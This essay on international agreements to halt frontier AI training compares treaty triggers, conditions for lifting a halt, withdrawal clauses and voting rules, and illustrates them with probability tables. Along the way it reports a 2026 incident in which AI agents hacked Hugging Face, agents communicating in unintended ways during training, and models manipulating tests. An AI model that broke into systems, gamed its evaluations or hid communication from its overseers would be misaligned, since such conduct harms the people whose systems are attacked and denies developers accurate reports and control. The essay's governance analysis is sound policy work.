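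Somebody also has to classify the incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already runs a public incident log, which includes an entry on OpenAI's pause, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). But AI generates the entry's summary, and the OECD warns that the log does not represent its members' official views. A treaty would need an investigator whose findings the members agreed to accept. Once the investigator identified the developer responsible, that developer's training could stop automatically, but extending the halt to other companies would need a vote.

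Expert judgment can catch a danger that nobody wrote a rule for, but it is slow, depends on access, and can differ between experts. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate the July attack, and they published their report six weeks after its peak. Mission Local reported that the two groups had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Another expert might see the same evidence as an unusually destructive case of cheating on a test. Expert judgment should therefore force a vote by a fixed date or, at most, start a short pause that governments can end.

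| Trigger | When it would have fired |
|---|---|
| Compute limit of 10^24 FLOP | Before OpenAI finished training either model |
| "High" cybersecurity rating | By February 2026 |
| "Critical" cybersecurity rating | 7 August, for Astra |
| Incident, as California defines it | Never, according to the state official |
| Incident, defined as any break-in by a developer's AI | About 20 July, when OpenAI identified its own agents |
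| Report by outside experts | 26 August |

Automatic triggers would cause some needless pauses, but people left to make the decision may dismiss valid warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes treated automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies meeting in Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024) reports that the promise had no legal force and did not define the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's later policy for promising to pause "when necessary" without saying precisely what would trigger a pause.

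The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when they approached danger thresholds, and that some had made pausing conditional on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns.

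OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training anyway, so a weaker promise did not rule out a pause. But outsiders could not have predicted when either company would stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company that will pause only if its rivals do has a reasonable concern about competition, which a trigger binding all of them would address.

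### Agreeing on warning signs first

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants the United States and China to agree on warning signs before either builds a dangerous model. In Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, she proposes that certain development steps slow down or pause when the agreed signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. Her examples are:

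- AI doing rapidly more AI research on its own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual jumps in computing use
- development methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

She argues that this does not require trust or shared values, because neither government gains from losing control of AI.

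At least one such sign appeared before the July attack. OpenAI found that unintended communication among its agents had risen sharply during training, as Forlini reported. Under Wagman's plan, that finding might have stopped the work weeks before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed. But only OpenAI could see the increase, so the plan would need independent evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei has proposed. It would also need numerical thresholds, because a government that wanted to keep training could otherwise deny that a jump in computing was "unusual".

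Like Barnett, the research agenda *AI Red Lines* warns that the point of no return could pass without anyone noticing, which is another reason to decide early which signs should trigger a halt.

### How earlier treaties end

Governments also have to decide when training may resume. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that defined what success would end the treaty. Most instead explain how a dissatisfied member can leave.

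The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons was to last 15 years, with an optional five-year extension. Either side could withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a similar withdrawal clause and no end date, and the United States left it in 2002. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, any member could end the whole agreement after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, as Japan eventually did.

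The ozone treaties took a more useful approach. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments that were unsure what to restrict committed mainly to research. Two years later, they agreed to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for research to come first. He would start with the limits and use the time gained to work out the conditions for relaxing them.

### Choosing a lifting condition

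Finke judges a lifting condition by four criteria. It should track the real level of risk (accuracy), leave little doubt about whether it has been met (verifiability), preserve each state's control over its own affairs (sovereignty), and have worked in earlier treaties (precedent). He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty. His ratings show that no option does well on everything:

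| Lifting condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Safety progress, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

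A fixed term is the simplest way to end a halt, but the halt would then expire whether or not AI had become safer. Developers could also spend the halt preparing for its end. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and the treaty did not restrict research, a training run just after a five-year halt would be as effective as one using 243 times as much compute when the halt began.

A medium accuracy score seems generous for an incident-free period as a criterion for ending a halt. People would use only already permitted models during the halt, so a few years without incidents would provide little evidence about stronger ones. Anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could also deliberately cause an incident.

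Safety progress is the most accurate condition for ending a halt, but governments would have to decide what to ask experts. If they asked for the overall chance of catastrophe, a government that worried mostly about unemployment might reject an answer based on the risk of rogue AI. Experts could more easily settle a narrower question, such as whether a model resists every attempt to make it produce harmful material.

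Safety tests can make an AI system look safer than it is. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards, and none of them found a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A halt set to end on the first result would have ended too early.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the member states would have to accept them. If the states could not agree after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the halt continues until both Council members agree to relax it.

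### Four months' notice

Finke would also let any state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. His example is a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to resume training at about the time the outsider could start.

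That leaves almost no margin for spotting the construction late. If the members noticed it a month late, the outsider would get a month's head start, unless the members could track or block its chips. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, roughly a quarter had notice periods shorter than four months.

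### Why one vote may stop training but not restart it

One worrying test result can be a good reason to stop a training run, but restarting it requires dealing with every serious danger that anyone has found. A needless halt of a few weeks wastes money, whereas a premature restart could produce a model that nobody can reliably delete. It is therefore reasonable to let one government stop a run but require wider agreement before it resumes.

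When two governments must both sign a chip's operating licence, the government that stopped a run can also keep it stopped. Even if the developer fixes the fault that a safety test found, that government can keep asking for more tests.

This makes even a short halt look dangerous. Suppose a month without training would cost a country $2 billion, and losing frontier AI for good would cost it $1 trillion. A 1% chance of the short halt becoming permanent would add an expected loss of $10 billion, five times the cost of the halt. The government might then oppose a halt it would otherwise accept, and its companies would have a strong reason to hide failed tests. OpenAI and Anthropic kept control over restarting, which probably made it easier for them to stop. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, after meeting requirements it had written itself.

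Training could also resume in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of them as faulty, and reinstated those only after staff had fixed them. Governments could similarly let the safest runs restart first and raise the compute limit gradually, as Finke suggests.

A halt called by one government could also expire after a few weeks unless other governments voted to extend it. That would remove most of the fear of a permanent stop, but a developer could wait out the halt without fixing anything.

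## Voting rules compared

A rule that requires fewer votes for a halt will stop more of the dangerous training runs, but also more of the harmless ones. The voting rule also determines which governments can shield their own companies, and the United States and China would probably judge it mainly on that.

### Illustration: five states vote on a training run

Suppose five states on a council vote independently on whether to halt a training run. If the run is dangerous, each state votes for a halt with probability 0.7. If it is harmless, each still votes for a halt with probability 0.1, because tests sometimes give false alarms. These probabilities are invented to illustrate how much the voting rule matters.

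If one vote is enough, the council misses a dangerous run only when all five states vote against a halt, which has probability 0.3^5, or 0.002. If all five must agree, the council halts a dangerous run with probability 0.7^5, or 0.168. Adding up the chances of each possible number of votes gives the other results.

| Votes needed for a halt | Chance of halting a dangerous run | Chance of halting a harmless run | Chance of a mistaken halt within a year |
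|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.998 | 0.410 | 99.8% |
| Any two | 0.969 | 0.081 | 64% |
| Any three (a simple majority) | 0.837 | 0.009 | 10% |
| All five | 0.168 | 0.00001 | 0.01% |
| Three, including both of two named powers | 0.477 | 0.003 | 3% |

The figures in the last column are for a council that votes every month in a year when no run is dangerous. Under the two-vote rule, the chance of a year without a mistaken halt is (1 − 0.081)^12, or about 36%.

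Requiring two votes instead of one seems worthwhile, because it prevents four fifths of the mistaken halts and misses only 3% more of the dangerous runs. The choice between two votes and three is harder. If one run in ten is dangerous, requiring two votes is better than requiring three only if missing a dangerous run is at least five times as bad as stopping a harmless one. Requiring one vote is better than requiring two only if a miss is at least about a hundred times as bad. Someone who expects a dangerous model to kill everyone would consider a miss at least that bad, but a government that mainly fears an expensive cyberattack might not consider it even five times as bad.

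A council that misses a danger in one month may catch it in the next. If its votes in different months were also independent, a dangerous run would continue for about two monthly votes on average before the council stopped it under the named-powers rule, and about six under unanimity, by which time the developer might have finished the model.

### When one state is alarmed and four are not

In the illustration, a harmless run is about twelve times as likely as a dangerous one to get exactly one vote for a halt. A halt that four of the five states oppose is therefore usually a mistake, even if the fifth votes sincerely.

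*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a general problem for groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for the group, but each estimates the action's value with some random error, and whoever makes the highest estimate acts first. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, an action with a true value of −1 still goes ahead about half the time in a group of four.

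If one government's vote is enough to halt training, the decision depends on the most worried government. Requiring unanimity has the reverse effect, because any government can block a halt and the decision then depends on the least worried one.

Bostrom and his coauthors recommend that each person ask why nobody else wants to act, and demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, a single decision-maker should act on any positive estimate, but each of four should wait for an estimate of at least 1. This advice is sensible for governments that trust one another's judgment, but less useful to a government that thinks the other four are protecting their companies. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and his coauthors concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

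One argument for still letting a single state stop training is that advanced AI could threaten everyone, so every major power should have to consent to its development. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments might embrace such a veto for this reason. They think it would be more practical if it covered only chips used for research, not those running existing models. That limit would make a mistaken halt less disruptive but no less likely.

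### Shared evidence, alliances and rivalry

The illustration rests on the same reasoning as Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the votes are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Jury Theorems* calls the assumption of independence "highly problematic". *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* gives one reason, which is that if the evidence jurors share is misleading, adding more jurors will not correct the resulting error.

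States voting on a training run might well rely on one report from the few evaluators with access to the model. If all five followed that report, every rule in the table would give the same 70% chance of halting a dangerous run and 10% chance of halting a harmless one. If they all followed it half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance of a mistaken halt under the three-vote rule would rise from 0.9% to 5.4%. Paying for a second, separate team of testers might therefore improve decisions more than adding another state to the council.

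Alliances have a similar effect. If the five states were the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan, and the three allies always voted with Washington, the two-vote and three-vote rules would both let the United States decide alone. China's vote would never change the result.

Agreement among allies can even be a bad sign. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan argues that a ruler who controlled the court would produce a unanimous verdict, whereas a dissenting vote suggested that the judges were voting freely.

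If one power may have told the others how to vote, a unanimous vote can be much weaker evidence of danger than a split one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one power has told all five states to vote for a halt. A unanimous vote would then be only about four times as likely for a dangerous run as for a harmless one, while a four-to-one vote would be 800 times as likely. In the Sanhedrin, junior judges voted first so that they would not defer to their seniors. An AI council could likewise have its less powerful members vote before the United States and China, but this would not help if either country had already told them how to vote.

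The effect of rivalry between states depends on the voting rule. Suppose one state always votes for a halt because it wants time to catch up. The chance of stopping a harmless run rises to 1 under the one-vote rule and 0.344 under the two-vote rule, but only to 0.052 under the three-vote rule. If instead one state never votes for a halt, because the run belongs to its own company, the chance of stopping a dangerous run falls to 0.916 under the two-vote rule, 0.652 under the three-vote rule and zero under unanimity.

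Even governments that only wanted the right answer might not vote on their own evidence. When a jury must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror who realises this may assume that the others have good evidence, and vote to convict despite having doubts. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that unanimity can then make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely. In response, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) argues that unanimity does better once the model includes mistrials and lets jurors talk to one another.

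The same reasoning applies when all five governments must consent for training to continue. A government with one worrying test result might consent anyway, assuming the other four would have objected if the danger were real. Discussion before the vote would help, as it does in Coughlan's model. But jurors who want a correct verdict have little reason to mislead one another, whereas a government might gain months of progress by hiding what it knows.

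### A majority that must include the United States and China

Requiring a majority that includes both the United States and China would be much easier for them to accept, because neither could be outvoted. If the two powers could halt a run by themselves, they would halt a dangerous run with probability 0.49 and a harmless one with probability 0.01. Requiring a third state to agree would prevent almost three quarters of the mistaken halts and barely reduce the justified ones.

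The rule misses more than half of the dangerous runs even when both powers vote honestly, and it does much worse when one of them is protecting its own company. If that government would vote to halt a dangerous run with probability 0.2 instead of 0.7, the chance of a halt falls to 0.136, compared with 0.705 under a simple majority and 0.931 under the two-vote rule. Barring the developer's government from voting, as the chemical weapons and test ban treaties do for inspections, would fix this but also remove the rule's main attraction.

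Aarne and Petrie explain that a major power would want this protection because other states could otherwise use their votes to restrict a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, or to force the leading country to share its technology. But they suggest that governments might accept a supermajority rule if they were unsure whether they would be the country it restrained. The United States, as the current leader, has little doubt that it would be.

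Smaller countries would have little reason to support a rule that gave named powers such an advantage. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a group of smaller countries act as a single member with its own veto. This would give them real influence, but they would first have to agree among themselves, which could take longer than a training run.

### Weighted votes and the IMF's 85% rule

Votes can also be weighted. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives more votes to members with larger quotas, their financial commitments to the fund. Its most important decisions need 85% of the total vote. The United States has held about 16.5% since 2016, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, so the other members can't reach 85% without it.

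The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists the decisions that the United States can block alone, including gold sales, the expulsion of a member and amendments to the fund's founding agreement. Suspending a member's voting rights needs only 70% of the vote, so the United States cannot block it alone. An AI treaty could similarly set a lower threshold for a two-week halt than for a permanent ban.

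The 85% rule also applies to changes in the quotas, so the United States can block any redistribution that would end its veto. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but its votes have not kept pace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Researchers at Boston University calculate that strictly applying the IMF's current formula, an option they call a non-starter, would raise China's voting share from 6.08% to 13.84% and cut the American share to 13.99%. Neither country could then block a decision alone.

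China's dissatisfaction helped motivate it to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes, 26.4%. A country that felt underrepresented on an AI council could similarly leave by building its own chips and refusing to recognise the council's decisions.

Voting weight is a poor guide to influence. Researchers often measure a member's power by the share of all possible combinations of other members' votes in which its own vote would change the result. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reviews IMF studies that use this measure. One early study found that a proposed change would reduce the voting weight of 38 countries but increase their power. Another found that the United States had much more power than its share of votes suggested, and that the 85% rule severely limited the fund's ability to make decisions.

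Whether AI training continues or stops by default matters as much as how the votes are weighted. Suppose the United States has 40% of the votes, China 30%, and the other three states 10% each. If a halt needs 85%, both powers and at least two of the other states must agree. With the probabilities in the illustration, the council would halt a dangerous run with probability 0.384 and a harmless one with probability 0.0003. If training instead needs 85% to continue, the United States or China could stop it alone, as could any two of the other states together. The probability of a halt would then be 0.981 for a dangerous run and 0.213 for a harmless one.

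The members would also have to agree on what the weights measure. Weighting votes by computing power would give the United States a large advantage and reward countries for building the data centres that the treaty was meant to restrain. Weighting them by population would favour India and China. Whatever the measure, the treaty should update the weights automatically, because a country about to lose its blocking share would otherwise use it to prevent the update.

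### The Intelsat model

Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system, gave the United States more control than the IMF does. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded it in 1964. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on new members' votes ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%.

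Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least some European countries had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, some decisions, including those on budgets and launches, needed only 8.5% beyond the American votes, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

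A falling threshold could be useful for lifting a halt. Resuming training might need four votes out of five at first and three after 60 days, so that two opposing governments could delay a restart by at most 60 days. The danger is that a developer's government would wait for the threshold to fall.

The United States got its favourable terms by agreeing to renegotiate them later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share of the votes at 40%. That bargain suited a country that cared most about early decisions. China might doubt that the United States would give up its control of AI as willingly, since the early decisions could determine who leads for decades.

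Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would build AGI together, and members would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10^27 FLOP. Forethought calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

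The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block a deployment. But companies could buy shares without voting rights. If they bought all 23% of the shares on offer to newcomers, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, just over two thirds, leaving the other founders' consent as the only real limit on American control.

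Approving an outside training run is not on the proposal's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently grant or refuse permission alone. But enforcing the rules is on the list, so the United States could forbid a run and then lack the votes to enforce the ban.

Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, mainly to prevent the United States from seizing control. If one leader could use them alone, any of the nine countries could stop training regardless of the formal votes. At the illustration's false-alarm rate, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the nine would want to stop a harmless run.

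Under the proposal, the United States would get shared costs, foreign talent and secure chip supplies in return for giving its allies some influence. China would get a much weaker deal. It could buy a minority stake but would not be a founder, because the proposal assumes that Washington would refuse to accept it as one. If China agreed to stop its own frontier training on those terms, it would be relying on American allies to restrain the United States.

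### Short halts that need confirmation

A treaty could require few votes to start a short halt and more to extend it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a similar process for temporary changes to training limits, except that one official starts them.

Suppose any two of the five states can halt training for two weeks, and the halt then lapses unless three vote to confirm it. If no state changes its mind, the council stops a dangerous run at least briefly with probability 0.969, and confirms the halt with probability 0.837. It stops a harmless run with probability 0.081, but about nine in ten of those halts lapse. With monthly votes, harmless training would lose about two weeks a year on average.

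The two weeks would be most valuable if the states used them to gather evidence. If joint testing raised each state's chance of recognising a dangerous run from 0.7 to 0.9, even the rule that requires both named powers to agree would halt such a run with probability 0.81 instead of 0.477. The treaty should therefore give inspectors access to the model as soon as a short halt begins.

Governments could abuse short halts by calling one after another. To prevent this, a treaty could allow each state to take part in only one unconfirmed halt a year. Since each halt needs two states, five states could cause at most two such halts a year, or four weeks of lost training. A state should get its vote back if inspectors later confirm that the danger was real.

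China might still object that it had no likely partner on a council with three American allies. Letting the United States and China each start a short halt alone would meet that objection and raise the maximum loss to six weeks a year. American companies would dislike that, but it is a far smaller risk than a Chinese veto with no time limit.

### Which rule could work

| Rule for a halt | Safety | Risk of abuse | Speed | Acceptability to the United States and China |
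|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one state | Very high | Very high, since one rival can stop training | Immediate | Very low |
| Any two of five | High | Moderate; favours states with allies | Fast | Low, especially for China |
| Simple majority | Fairly high if votes are independent | Moderate, since a bloc of three controls the result | Moderate | Low for a power outside the bloc |
| Unanimity | Very low | Any state can shield its own company | Slow | High, because it demands little |
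| Majority including both powers | Low for runs in either country | Either power can shield its own companies | Slow if they disagree | High |
| Weighted votes, 85% needed | Low | Anyone with a blocking share can shield its companies | Slow | High only for those with a blocking share |
| Two votes for two weeks, then a majority including both powers | High at first, lower afterwards | Limited to a few weeks a year | Fast | Moderate |

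The combination in the last row seems the most promising. A simple majority would be safer for the confirming vote, but the United States and China are unlikely to let other states impose a lasting halt on them. They might accept a short halt, especially if it also stopped the large training clusters of the states that called it.

This rule would not force either power to confirm a halt. If two states stopped an American run and joint tests found it dangerous, the United States could still vote against an extension. Training would then resume on the fifteenth day, and the other governments would have no agreed way to stop it.
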